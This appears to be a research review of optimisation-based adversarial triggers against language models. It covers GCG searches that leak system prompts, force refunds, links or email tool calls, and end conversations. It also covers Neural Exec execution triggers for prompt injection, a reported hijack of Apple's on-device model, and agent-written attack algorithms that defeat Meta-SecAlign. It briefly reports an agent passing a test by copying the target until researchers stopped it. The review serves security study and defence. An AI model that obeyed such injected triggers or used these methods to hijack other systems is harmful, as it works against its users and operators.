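For the false facts, the target text said that Dwight Schrute, a television comedy character, was president and that the capital was in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. The model printed this text and then added similar claims. Without the trigger, it corrected such claims. This test was narrower than Bailey's Eiffel Tower task, which tested whether one falsehood would change the answers to 20 different questions.

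The runaway attack was meant to produce very long replies, and its search target was the phrase "Hello There" repeated 24 times. The model didn't simply repeat the phrase, but the attack still worked, because the model broke out of its usual chat format and produced thousands of tokens of gibberish. The longest reply under attack had 7,382 tokens, compared with 178 for the longest of 50 ordinary replies. Such replies would be expensive for a company paying for the computing, though a limit on reply length would prevent the damage.

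Geiping and colleagues also found triggers, some as short as 16 tokens, that made the model end the conversation at once, whatever request came before them. They searched for text that would make the model produce a single token, the one that marks the end of a reply. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but the same kind of trigger could interrupt an agent halfway through a task. Other triggers made the model refuse whatever request preceded them, and another made it repeat the whole conversation so far instead of only the system prompt.

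Searches for different behaviours often found the same tricks. Many triggers looked like fragments of program code, and the model responded as though it were running the program instead of talking to someone. Some switched between languages. Others contained near-copies of the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, or left a bracket open so that the model would continue the attacker's text as if it were its own. The refund triggers often named imaginary people who approved of the refund. Certain tokens recurred, including brackets and "glitch tokens", which are entries in the model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in its training data.

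None of these tricks seems to be essential. When Geiping and colleagues removed brackets and programming keywords from the permitted tokens, the search for system-prompt leaks did worse but still found some triggers that worked. Triggers for different behaviours overlap, which suggests that parts of one might be useful for another, but in these experiments the researchers searched separately for each behaviour.

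Many of the refund triggers also contained scrambled pieces of the reply they were meant to cause, such as words for "glad", "offer", "complete" and "bank". Similarly, when the patch in Bailey's images could appear anywhere in the picture, the search produced recognisable words from the malware sentence. Both searches had partly arrived at the simple method of showing the model what to write. But this can't fully explain why the triggers worked, because the text that produced a web link consisted entirely of Chinese characters and couldn't have spelled out the address.

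### What the searches couldn't do

Restricting the attacker to fewer kinds of token often made no difference, but sometimes it made the attack fail most of the time. When Geiping and colleagues allowed only the 1,582 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens that contain no letters, triggers still produced the digits 100% of the time and leaked 80% of the system prompt on average, but the refund attack's success rate fell to 9.75%. A plausible reason is that the refund attack, unlike the leak, relied on words, since a refund trigger restricted to ordinary word tokens succeeded 100% of the time.

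When the search could use only the 94 single characters, the score for the digits fell to 31%. Prompt length is unlikely to be the cause, because even ten characters from a set of 94 can carry more information than the target, a number of about 15 digits. Either few such prompts make the model produce the digits, or GCG is bad at finding them. The same 94 characters were enough to end a conversation, with scores of 100% for one trigger and 73% for another.

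Smaller sets of tokens would have been useful to an attacker. One contained 64 invisible tokens, which would let an attacker hide the trigger completely. Another contained 48 tokens that display as letters covered in stacked accents. The searches had trouble producing realistic attacks from either set. They also struggled with a public competition task that required obtaining a specific reply using only emoji.

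Geiping and colleagues also tried to cause numerical overflow. Models often do their arithmetic in a 16-bit format, which can't hold very large numbers. A text that pushed a number inside the model past that limit would make the reply fail, and a provider that processes many users' requests together might lose all of their replies. Long strings of nonsense raised the model's internal numbers, but never far enough. The search is difficult because the calculation becomes unstable near the limit, so the attacker would need a more precise number format than the victim's.

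Some attacks also wore off after the forced opening, partly because of the open brackets. The model completes the text inside the bracket, closes it, and goes back to answering normally.

Searches could also fail. Of the runs that tried to make models give a chosen link, one on Vicuna-7B never found a usable trigger. Each success rate in the study comes from sampling one finished trigger 50 times, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that every search for that behaviour would succeed. Bailey and colleagues likewise reported their best text results. Both studies are therefore better evidence of which triggers GCG can find than of how often its searches succeed.

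### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement about fixed strings comes from how replies are scored. Bailey and colleagues also measured edit distance, the number of characters one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's reply into the target. For the malware sentence the average was 11.82, while an empty reply would have scored 58. Since 13.5% of replies needed no edits, the rest needed about 14 on average. Most replies contained the entire sentence, so those edits mainly removed a few extra words at the end.

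On the measure that Geiping and colleagues used, a reply that contains the whole target gets the full score whatever follows it. The text baseline would have scored over 50% on that measure instead of 13.5%. That is still well below the images' score, but it would hardly have suggested that text can't work. The right rule depends on the attack. Extra words after a link might make a user suspicious, or might change the address if they ran straight on from it. In the malware sentence, the address comes in the middle, so extra words at the end would have left the link intact.

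A more lenient rule wouldn't show that the email attack worked. The replies' average edit distance from the target command was 93.69, more than the length of the whole command without the user's message. The replies often included fragments of the command, such as the name of the email function, but they didn't fill in the message and they continued with other text. Partial credit for these fragments would raise the score above zero even though the attack sent no emails.

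The rival figure of 54.7% is also hard to interpret, because average overlap doesn't measure how many replies contained a complete command. Geiping and colleagues show an example that worked, so the share isn't zero, but it could be well below 54.7%. Scores of 100% don't have this ambiguity, because they require the whole target to appear in every reply. Even those replies might fail an exact-match test if the model kept writing after the target.

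Geiping and colleagues also had the advantage of longer triggers. They used 64 tokens for the refund and 256 for the digits and the links, compared with Bailey's 32. Their measurements suggest that longer targets need longer triggers, and an email command containing a copied message is a long target. But their 16-token triggers for ending a conversation show that a short trigger is enough when the model only has to choose one token.

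The range of contexts differed too. A trigger in Bailey's baseline had to work for 1,000 user messages that weren't used to find it. The refund trigger had to work in only one context, known in advance, and the link trigger had to work for only one fixed translation request.

Some triggers did work across varied contexts, though. The trigger that ended conversations had to make the model produce only one correct token, and it worked after random instructions from Alpaca, the same collection that Bailey and colleagues used. The leaking trigger worked on new system prompts, but it only had to make the model copy text, without building a command around it. Finding a trigger seems to be hard when it must work in unknown contexts and make the model copy text into an exact template.

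The email attack on system prompts is the closest to a direct comparison between the studies. Like the attack that copies a user's message, it copies text that changes from one test to the next into a command of the attacker's choosing. Adding the command made the task harder, cutting the score on the 7B model from 90.4% to 54.7%. A system prompt may be easier to copy than a user's message, which can be about anything, because it always comes at the start and has a familiar form.

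The models also differed. On Llama 2 13B, the language model LLaVA was built from, Geiping and colleagues reached 62% for leaking system prompts, about the same as their weakest runs on the 7B model. A short trigger for profanity scored 43% on the 13B model, while several scored 100% on the 7B model. On the 70B model, the refund attack scored 41% to 43%, but a trigger for digits still worked every time. Larger models in this family were somewhat harder to hijack in some of the tests, though with only one or two triggers each, the differences could partly be luck. Model size alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 54.7% to zero.

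LLaVA had also received further training to work with images. Bailey and colleagues suspected that this had undone some of the safety training, because the model complied with 4% of harmful requests even when the image was an ordinary photograph. If so, it made jailbreaks easier but not the other two behaviours, which would help explain why text did so much better on jailbreaks.

The two studies disagree less about the malware sentence than their figures suggest, since GCG usually did make LLaVA write it. The failure to leak the user's message is more genuine. Most likely, 32 tokens were too few for GCG to find a text that worked across so many messages and got the format exactly right. One could test this by running the same search on the same model with 32, 64 and 256 tokens, and scoring every reply by both rules.

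Both studies also put the trigger in the user's message, so neither shows what would happen if the same text appeared in a web page or email that the model had been trained to treat as untrusted.

### Newer models

Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests one search method on several unrelated behaviours in newer models. The closest is probably *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025), which adapts GCG to five objectives against reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering). The attacker plants a string that the model is likely to copy into its output, and optimises the string so that the text the model writes next serves the attacker's aim.

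Ideally the string would work for every user instruction and for everything the model might write before copying it. The attacker can't know either of these, so the method first assumes that one fixed piece of output comes before the copied string, and then that what follows depends on neither the user's prompt nor the rest of the planted text. These assumptions make the search practical, but the attack may fail when they don't hold. The problem of unknown contexts grows with reasoning models, because the model's own reasoning becomes part of the context that the attacker can't see.

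Research on search methods has mostly focused on jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and Sharif applied the methods to other tasks, such as evading classifiers that detect prompt injections and recovering the prompt behind a generated image. They also used a black-box jailbreak method to attack one of OpenAI's closed embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search engines. These results show that the search algorithms can serve different goals, but not that a modern chat model can be made to do several different things, since most of the other targets were other kinds of model. Testing this with the toolkit would be fairly easy, because a researcher can change the target text and keep everything else the same.

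Other recent studies each address one of the difficulties that separated the two older studies. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) addresses unknown contexts by searching for each trigger over many prompts at once. Each prompt combined a web page with the agent's instructions, its list of possible actions and a plausible user goal. The researchers cut the page at a point where an outsider could plausibly add text, and put the trigger there. This setup is closer to a real injection than that of either older study, because the trigger arrives in outside data and the user's goal varies. However, the researchers still searched for each trigger with a single target sequence in mind.

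*OTora* (2026) tests whether text can produce a working tool call, which Bailey's baseline failed to do. It targets a shopping agent running on Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and newer model than those in most of the earlier tests. A trigger counted as a success only if the target tokens appeared in the agent's response and led to a valid call to an outside tool. GCG succeeded 85% of the time, and two later methods succeeded 87% and 89% of the time. The GCG search took 66 minutes on one data-centre processor.

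This is good evidence that the email result on LLaVA was not due to a general inability of text to trigger commands. But the two tasks aren't equally hard. In its standard set-up, *OTora* keeps five versions of the target, written with the help of tokens to which the agent already assigns high probability, so the search can choose a wording that the model is more likely to produce. Bailey and colleagues fixed every character of the target in advance except the user's message, which the model had to copy.

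Scoring is still a problem in newer work. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which tests GCG on models of up to 20 billion parameters, points out that many jailbreak studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and that this greatly overestimates how often attacks work. Exact match underestimated success, because it missed most of the malware sentences. Using the lenient rule for jailbreaks and the strict one for everything else would make text attacks look more specialised than they are.

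Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a judge predicted which injections would succeed against agents based on GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For the Qwen agent, it identified every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successes did work. The others failed when the agent tried to carry them out. Relying on this judge alone would have almost doubled the number of successes reported for Qwen.

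Most of the same paper's attacks failed against GPT-5. This result is much worse than *OTora*'s on Llama, but the cause could be either GPT-5's training against injection or its secret weights, which keep outsiders from running GCG on it directly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a multi-behaviour search with full access to a current frontier model.

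## How long and how exact an output a text can force

The malware sentence and the email command are only two targets, and how well a search does may depend on the target's wording. Ordinary sentences are also partly predictable, so once a trigger has forced the first few words, the model supplies many of the others on its own. To measure control more precisely, several researchers have searched for triggers that force meaningless targets, such as strings of random tokens.

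### Why random strings are a useful test

A target of ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has no topic or tone, so the search can't succeed by steering the model towards a subject on which it would write something similar. The string almost certainly appears nowhere in the training data, so the trigger can't work as a cue for memorised text. The earlier tokens don't help to predict the later ones, and each takes about 15 bits to specify, so the trigger has to supply about 150 bits. By the counting argument, hardly any random string has a trigger shorter than itself.

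The output a real attacker wants is usually easier to force than a random string, since even an unfamiliar link has predictable parts. But tests with random strings tend to leave out what makes real attacks difficult, such as a system prompt, an unknown user request and training against prompt injection. These tests measure how precisely text can steer a model when little else in the input influences the output.

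### Trigger length and target length

Geiping and colleagues used digits as the target output, which can be random but have only ten possible values. With 256 trigger tokens, they made Llama 2 produce a chosen 15-digit number every time. The trigger is long for this output, since 15 digits contain about 50 bits, while 256 tokens, each chosen from the 25,420 available to the search, can carry about 3,700.

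They then varied the length of both the trigger and the number. They found that longer numbers needed longer triggers, and suggested that the two lengths grow in proportion. But the results were noisy, because each search involves a lot of chance, and the trigger may have to grow faster than the number. If so, each addition to the trigger would force less extra output than the one before, and the model's limit on input length would cap the output fairly soon. They also warned that the relationship depends strongly on the search method.

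Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, used fully random tokens to measure how many input tokens a search must control to force each output token. The model was Pythia-70M, an open model with only 70 million parameters and no chat training. The input was 40 random tokens, and the search could replace a set number of tokens at the start. It went through those positions once, from left to right, tried every token in the vocabulary at each one and kept the best. To force the target half the time, it had to replace about 12 tokens for a one-token target, 17 for two tokens and 33 for four. Fort's overall estimate is about eight input tokens for each output token.

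Going from two target tokens to four doubled the number of prompt tokens needed, which fits a proportional relationship, but targets this short are weak evidence about long outputs. The figure of eight prompt tokens per target token is also probably too high, because Fort's search, unlike GCG, couldn't go back and change an early token after changing a later one. Still, the number needed for the first target token is close to what Bhargava and colleagues found with GCG on a much larger model, where prompts of up to ten tokens forced a randomly drawn token 46% of the time.

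### Text that the model has memorised

A short prompt can force a long output if the model already contains most of the information. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used this to define memorisation. For a target text *y*, they look for the shortest prompt *x*\* that makes the model output exactly *y* under greedy decoding, and compute

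$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where the bars count tokens. They treat a text from the training data as memorised if this ratio is above one.

Repeated GCG searches can approximate the shortest prompt that forces a given output, since nobody can check every possible prompt. The first search uses five random tokens. If it succeeds, the next search uses one token fewer, and if it fails, the next one uses five more. The result is an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, since GCG may miss a shorter one.

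They tested the Pythia models on four kinds of text. They never found a prompt shorter than the string itself for any of 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they found shorter prompts for 47% of a set of famous quotations. The share fell to 11% when ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, so the model had mostly stored the exact words and not just the ideas. They also found shorter prompts for some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, but for none of the sentences from news articles published after training.

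We can learn little about GCG or the models from the result for random strings. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt, and even a perfect search would almost certainly have found none among 100. Shorter prompts could exist for some of the news sentences, because English is far more predictable than random tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the models can't generally compress ordinary language in this way, but GCG may instead have failed to find prompts that exist. Random search gave the same pattern with slightly worse results, so a quirk of GCG's gradient is a less likely explanation, but both searches may have been too weak.

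A few optimised tokens can force a model to produce memorised text, even against instructions. When the researchers asked the chat version of Llama 2 for a famous quotation, adding two tokens found by search made it produce one particular quotation. A system prompt that forbade famous quotations stopped this, but a new search found another short suffix that worked. Over five quotations, the output was on average more than four times as long as the optimised part of the prompt, with or without the ban. This ratio somewhat overstates the trigger's effect, because it leaves out the request itself, which had already asked for a quotation.

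Schwarzschild and colleagues also mention outputs that are long without being memorised. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 is a few tokens long and produces thousands. An output is harder to force when it contains more information that the model can't supply, and length matters only so far as it adds such information. An attacker's own web address is short, but the model can't supply most of it. Geiping and colleagues searched for triggers that would produce a video link that was probably in Llama 2's training data, and for others that would produce a link that was not in the data.

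### Control through vectors

Fort's main experiments attacked the vectors that represent tokens inside the model instead of the tokens themselves, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens. The targets were again random strings. The search could add any numbers to the vectors of the first few input tokens, and ordinary gradient descent found them in 300 steps.

| | Attack on tokens | Attack on vectors |
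|---|---|---|
| Output tokens forced per input token | 0.12 | 24 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Both columns are for Pythia-70M. One freely chosen vector forced about 24 output tokens, 200 times as many as one freely chosen token did. On larger models, with longer vectors, one vector forced over 100 tokens. The models generated these outputs in the normal way, one token after another, so the control is much greater than in Jiang and Haghtalab's test on GPT-2, which set one vector for each output token.

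The second row shows that tokens are more efficient per bit than vectors. Each of Pythia-70M's vectors consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, whereas a token carries fewer than 16, so an attacker who controls vectors has about 500 times as many bits to work with. Fort suggests that vectors are less efficient because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The model also probably doesn't use all 16 bits of each number, in which case the true difference in efficiency is smaller. Fort concludes that restricting the attacker to tokens is in some sense a very powerful defence, because it leaves so few bits to choose.

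This would help explain why Bailey's images, which reach the language model as vectors, forced exact strings much more reliably than text did.

Fort also tried to make one set of altered vectors work in up to eight contexts at once, with a different random target in each. The longest target the attack could force shrank in proportion to the number of contexts. A trigger seems to have a limited total amount of control, which is divided among the contexts when their outputs are unrelated. Most hijacks should require less control, because the malware link is the same in every context and a copied message comes from the context itself.

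The distance between the altered vectors and the output mattered less. Putting up to 100 unrelated tokens between them didn't weaken the attack, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still forced about eight output tokens. Fort didn't test whether a trigger made of tokens keeps its strength over such distances.

### Search algorithms written by AI agents

If eight tokens per output token is partly due to a weak search, a stronger search should do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to find one by having AI agents write the search algorithms. An agent was given code and results for 33 published methods, then repeatedly wrote a new method, ran it and read the results. Across 100 such experiments, it moved from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B, all open models.

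Each target was ten random tokens, and the input contained only a 15-token trigger and the model's usual chat formatting. Every run had a budget of 10^17 arithmetic operations, a third of the budget in the *TROPT* comparison. The researchers judged the finished methods on targets that the agent had not seen. For comparison, they used a standard tuning program to try 100 settings on Qwen for each of the 25 best published methods.

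The most successful methods are based on ADC, a relaxation method from 2024. ADC runs gradient descent on several triggers at once, each made of mixtures of tokens, and counts how many of the target tokens the model still gets wrong. If the running average of that count is *w*, each position may hold a mixture of about $2^w$ tokens. This limit falls from 1,024 tokens when all ten target tokens are wrong to one when none are, so the mixtures turn into ordinary text as the attack starts to work. The agent combined ADC with a technique from another published method, which weakens the part of the gradient that passes through the model's normalisation layers, and then adjusted the settings. An agent running on a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. Two other relaxation methods, GBDA and PEZ, had ranked below GCG in *TROPT*, so the details of a relaxation evidently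 matter a lot.

On Qwen, the best of these methods, called v82, reached a loss of 0.26 on new targets. The paper compares this with 2.45 for a tuned version of I-GCG, an improved form of GCG. (Its full results list another tuned version at 2.24.)

### What the losses mean

The meaning of these numbers depends on whether a loss of 0.26 is the total for the ten target tokens or the average per token. The paper's formula for the loss is a sum, but its description of the winning algorithm uses an average. The size of the numbers strongly suggests an average. A model that gave all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10 per token, or 104 for the whole target. The worst methods in the paper scored 13 to 15 on Llama 2. These are plausible averages for a failed attack, since a model normally gives a random token even less than an equal share of probability. If they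 were totals, the failed attacks would have given each random token a probability of about one in four.

If the loss is an average, the probability of the whole ten-token target is

$$p = e^{-10 \times \text{loss}}.$$

A loss of 0.26 then gives a probability of about 7%, and 2.45 gives about 2 in 100 billion. (If the losses were totals, the probabilities would be 77% and 9%.) So v82 came close to forcing these strings, unlike the earlier methods.

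The share of targets that v82 forced exactly could be well above 7%, because that figure comes from a loss averaged over several targets. A method that forced nine strings with near certainty and had a loss of 2.6 per token on the tenth would also average 0.26. Something like this may have happened, since the losses varied a lot between runs. Greedy decoding also produces a string whenever each of its tokens is the most probable one, even if the probability of the whole string is low.

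When the software samples tokens, longer targets are harder to produce exactly. A trigger that gives each target token a probability of 99% produces a ten-token target 90% of the time and a 100-token target 37% of the time. Greedy decoding would produce both targets every time.

The results for Qwen favoured the new methods most. The table shows the average loss on new targets for all five models compared. The agent never worked on the last two, which have 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

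| Search method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| v53 (agent-written) | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| v82 (agent-written) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

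Averaged over the five models, v53 and v82 tie for first place, but no method is best on every model. On Llama 2, tuned GCG beat every agent-written method, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its original settings did best. Testing only GCG on Gemma-2-2B, or only ADC on Qwen, would have made the model seem much harder to control than it is.

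### Copying the target

A much simpler way to pass this test is to put the target inside the trigger and have the model repeat it. The trigger is 15 tokens long and the target is ten, which leaves five tokens to make the model repeat it. The researchers knew that a short instruction to repeat the target could work, but only one of the agents they tried, running on GPT-5.5, found the idea, in at most eight attempts. It started its search from a trigger that already contained the target. The loss on new targets was 0.04, which gives the whole target a probability of about 67%. The researchers wanted better search algorithms, so they told the agent to stop doing this and left the result out of their main comparison.

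The excluded result probably matters more for how much output a text can control. Copying takes one trigger token for each target token, plus a few to start it. By the counting argument, this is within a few tokens of the shortest possible trigger for almost any random string. A model that copies reliably therefore doesn't need Fort's eight trigger tokens per output token, or a trigger that grows faster than the target. Llama 2 would very likely have repeated a 15-digit number if a user had asked, and the request would have been much shorter than 256 tokens.

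Random targets are also a less pure test of search than they seem, because a search can still put the target into the trigger even when the target has no meaning to exploit. The measure used by Schwarzschild and colleagues excludes copying because it only counts prompts shorter than the target. They chose it partly because a model that was good at repeating text would otherwise appear to have memorised everything.

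Searches tend to find triggers that copy parts of the target, even when they don't start from such triggers, as the scrambled words in the refund triggers show. Copying puts the target in the planted text, where a filter for suspicious links or commands could catch it. It is also impossible if the attacker can only use tokens that don't appear in the target. The Chinese-character trigger that forced a web address is therefore better evidence of precise control than a trigger that contains its target.

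A model that treats web pages as data may ignore a request to copy text. The attacker's main problem is then getting the model to act on the request at all, which is harder than specifying the output.

### A model trained to resist injections

The researchers tested this with Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to follow instructions in a trusted part of the input and ignore any in an untrusted part. For each of 50 ordinary tasks, such as rewriting an email, they put the user's instruction in the trusted part and the material to work on in the untrusted part. They added a hand-written sentence after the material, telling the model to ignore its instructions and print one particular word. They put a 20-token trigger after that sentence. An attack succeeded if the model printed the word instead of doing the task.

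The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 tasks, while the best tuned version of an earlier method succeeded on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the Kimi agent's method succeeded 92% of the time and the Claude agent's 84%. The agent-written methods were developed on random strings, and nobody had adjusted them for either model or for prompt injection. They still worked better than the alternatives on this quite different task, which is good evidence that they are better general search methods.

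The examples in *Claudini* each contain a different trigger, so the 100% evidently reflects a separate search for each of the 50 tasks, with the user's instruction and the rest of the input known in advance, rather than one trigger that worked on all of them. Someone who plants text on a web page rarely has that information, or the gradients that these methods need. The researchers also gave the triggers to the model directly as tokens, so retokenisation might break some of them in a real document. To save memory, they ran the 70B model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so its resistance at full precision could be somewhat different.

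The target was also about as easy as an exact target can be, because it was a single word that the hand-written sentence had already told the model to print. Many of the triggers repeated the word in fragments that read like further instructions to print it. The test therefore shows that a search can get this model to act on untrusted text, but it shows hardly anything about how long an output the search can force.

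The GPT-5.5 agent's copying method had the lowest loss of all methods on random strings, but it did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned earlier methods. Including the target in the trigger helps a lot when the model will repeat any text it is given, but much less when the model has been trained to ignore that part of its input. Success then depends mainly on the search.

### Limits of the search and limits of the model

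The figures for Qwen show most directly that earlier attempts failed because GCG's search missed suitable triggers that did exist. Replacing GCG with v82 cut the average loss from 7.62 to 0.27 with the same model, trigger length and computing budget. The probability of producing the whole string rose from practically zero to about 7%.

The improvement also didn't need any deep new idea. The researchers say that the agents mostly recombined published methods and tuned their settings, and that the few new ideas were ways to escape when a search gets stuck. When the Claude agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the practice targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. Most of the necessary parts had been available since 2024, so it is risky to treat any failed search from before then, including Bailey's text baseline, as measuring what the model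 could resist.

The Llama 2 results are harder to explain. Even the best method had a loss of 3.05, which is too high to force a ten-token string. Llama 2 may have few triggers that force random strings, or it may have many that all these methods fail to find. It probably has some, because 15 tokens are enough to hold the target and a short cue to repeat it, and Llama 2 can repeat text. The researchers could easily check this by running the copying method on Llama 2.

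The counting argument's limit on trigger length is the only limit that clearly doesn't depend on the search. It hardly restricts an attacker who wants a link or a tool call, since these are short and partly predictable. At Fort's ratio, the malware sentence of about a dozen tokens would need a trigger of nearly 100 tokens, three times the length Bailey and colleagues allowed. At the ratio in the Qwen test, it would need about 18 tokens, although the trigger in that test didn't have to work for a thousand different user messages.

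Training against injection puts another kind of limit on the attacker, but the Meta-SecAlign result shows that this limit is hard to measure. The training protected the model on 18% of the tasks when tested with the best earlier method, but on none when tested with the new ones. A stronger search might also defeat other defences that look solid today. These tests asked for only one word, however. Testing whether the training limits longer outputs would require running the same searches on Meta-SecAlign with a complete tool call or a long random string as the target, and without the hand-written sentence that reveals the target.

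## One trigger or one trained attacker for many behaviours

The agent-written searches overcame Meta-SecAlign's training, but they started from scratch for each of the 50 tasks. An attacker with many aims would rather run one search and reuse the result. An execution trigger allows this if the same tokens work with any payload the attacker writes. Alternatively, the attacker can train a language model to write attack texts, then tell it which behaviour to cause.

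### How Neural Exec finds a trigger

Pasquini and colleagues put 15 tokens before the payload and five after it. Nobody has to write examples of the desired behaviour, because the search uses the model's own answer to the bare payload as its target. In the notation of their execution condition, the search looks for the trigger Υ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\Sigma,g}\Big[P\big(G(\alpha)\,\big|\,\Sigma(g \leftarrow \Upsilon(\alpha))\big)\Big].$$

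Here *g* is a passage of ordinary text, and the arrow means that the payload and its trigger are somewhere inside that passage. The average runs over payloads α as well as host prompts Σ, so a Neural Exec trigger scores well only if it works with many different payloads. Behaviour Matching averages only over contexts, so it builds one behaviour into the trigger.

At each step, the search draws a batch of payloads and host prompts, then proceeds much like GCG, except that it swaps several tokens at once in the early steps. The loss gives far more weight to the start of the answer than to the end, so in a 100-token answer the tenth token counts 81 times as much as the ninetieth. The start gets more weight because the model has to produce it unaided in a real attack, whereas during the search the software feeds it the correct opening. The search ends when the loss on 100 validation examples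 stops falling, usually after 150 to 250 steps.

The payloads came from Alpaca's roughly 50,000 instructions, which range from simple questions to programming tasks. Pasquini and colleagues left out any that a model could answer in fewer than 150 characters, because they expected short answers to give the search too little feedback. They made host prompts by combining system prompts, tasks and documents from several pools, which allowed about a million combinations. The tasks included summarising an article, documenting a piece of code, and answering a question from several retrieved passages. The search couldn't use line breaks, non-ASCII characters or the exact tags that mark instructions, because real applications may remove them.

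### Results on unseen payloads

For each of four open models, the researchers searched for a trigger, starting from random tokens, and tested it on 100 new pairs of payload and host prompt. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the four, judged whether each response carried out the payload. Responses that also completed the user's task still counted as successes. The triggers worked about 95% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 91% on average.

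On every model, the trigger succeeded at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten ones, even though those could use line breaks. The improvement was largest on OpenChat 3.5, at 500%, so the best handwritten trigger there must have worked less than about a fifth of the time.

These figures assume that the whole text reaches the model. Many applications cut documents into chunks and pass on only the ones that best match the user's question. In a simulation with 500-character chunks, the trigger and payload arrived intact about 80% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the overall success rate would be roughly 73%.

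A trigger usually works poorly on other models if the search for it started from random tokens. The one found this way for OpenChat did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models. When the search started from a handwritten trigger instead, the resulting trigger scored slightly lower on OpenChat but beat the handwritten triggers by 170% on the other open models. Triggers can also keep working after a model is fine-tuned. One found on Mistral-7B still beat the best handwritten trigger on five models that other developers had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B.

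RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a post by security researchers, reports that a Neural Exec trigger, combined with a way to bypass Apple's filters, hijacked the language model on Apple devices for 76 of 100 random prompts. Apple has since fixed the problem in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The method has therefore worked on a widely used commercial product, though the post doesn't report how varied the payloads were.

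### One goal in many contexts

Liu and colleagues also call their attack universal, but they mean that one trigger works for many user requests and documents. Each trigger is optimised for a particular attacker goal, so a new goal needs a new search. Their search adds the previous step's gradient to the current one, which helps when the examples in a batch have conflicting gradients. The triggers were 150 tokens long, and the search used only five training examples.

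The test covered 15 malicious goals on Llama 2 7B, with 1,400 inputs from seven tasks such as correcting grammar, detecting spam and summarising. On average, the triggers succeeded 81% of the time when the goal was one fixed response, 35% when the model had to add fixed text before a relevant answer, and 34% when it had to work the attacker's message into the answer. On summarising, which was not among the training instructions, success fell to 36% for the fixed response but rose to 66% for fixed text before an answer, the highest for that objective on any task, so an unfamiliar user request evidently doesn't always make the attack harder.

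Three handwritten attacks scored zero on every task and objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that these attacks looked effective in earlier studies because those studies used harmless target outputs. The searched triggers therefore clearly pass the plain-instruction test, at least on this model.

Later work has mostly kept the goal fixed and made the contexts more realistic. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, for example, the researchers had to modify a standard GCG library because it could only search for a trigger in a single prompt.

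### The case for calling an execution trigger a general hijack

Suppose a trigger makes a model treat any payload, in any context, as its user's instruction, even though the payload arrived as data. Then anyone who has the trigger can write a sentence to make the model do whatever it would do for its user.

The assumption about what the model can do is the safest. Chat models can follow a very wide range of instructions, including ones to print links, copy text and call tools. But the assumption excludes requests that the model would refuse from a user and exact outputs that it can't reliably produce when told to.

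The tests of Neural Exec also missed some of the outputs that matter most. Their payloads were tasks such as naming five famous paintings or writing interview questions. The filter on answer length removed payloads with short answers, and tool calls and links are usually short. The bank-link example shows that a trigger can cause such outputs, but the 91% doesn't measure how often. The search also didn't use payloads that depend on the user's data, such as an instruction to forward the user's message. The trigger would probably work for these too, because a model that takes the payload for an instruction can still read the rest of its input, but this needs testing.

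There is good evidence that the trigger changes how the model treats the payload. A handwritten trigger with the same payload worked at most half as often, so at least half of the successes depended on the trigger the search had found. Many of the search's triggers also contained plausible cues in the form of near-copies of the tags that open an instruction, although the search couldn't use the exact tags. Others had a different plausible cue, closing a bracket or code comment before the payload and opening a new one after it. Pasquini and colleagues interpret this as a compressed way of telling the model to ignore the surrounding text.

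They tested this reading with a new trigger, handwritten from these patterns. It beat all the earlier handwritten triggers on every model they tried, and on a closed ChatGPT model it worked about five times as often. Another version, with a near-copy of Mistral's instruction tag, did about as well as the triggers found by search on the two Mistral models. The exact tokens therefore matter less than the patterns, which fits their finding that two searches with the same settings produced equally effective triggers sharing only 5% of their tokens.

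The claim about all payloads and all contexts is literally false, since about 9% of the attacks failed. An attacker can tolerate failures scattered at random, but not failures concentrated on the kind of payload they need, and the average failure rate doesn't show which occurred. The test prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts, so they tested new combinations more than new kinds of application, and none involved an agent with tools.

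### Whether the payload does the real work

The payload chooses the behaviour, and an execution trigger only makes the model obey the payload. The trigger's 20 tokens contain no information about bank links or paintings, and they would be useless without a payload. One could therefore argue that the trigger isn't a general-purpose hijack.

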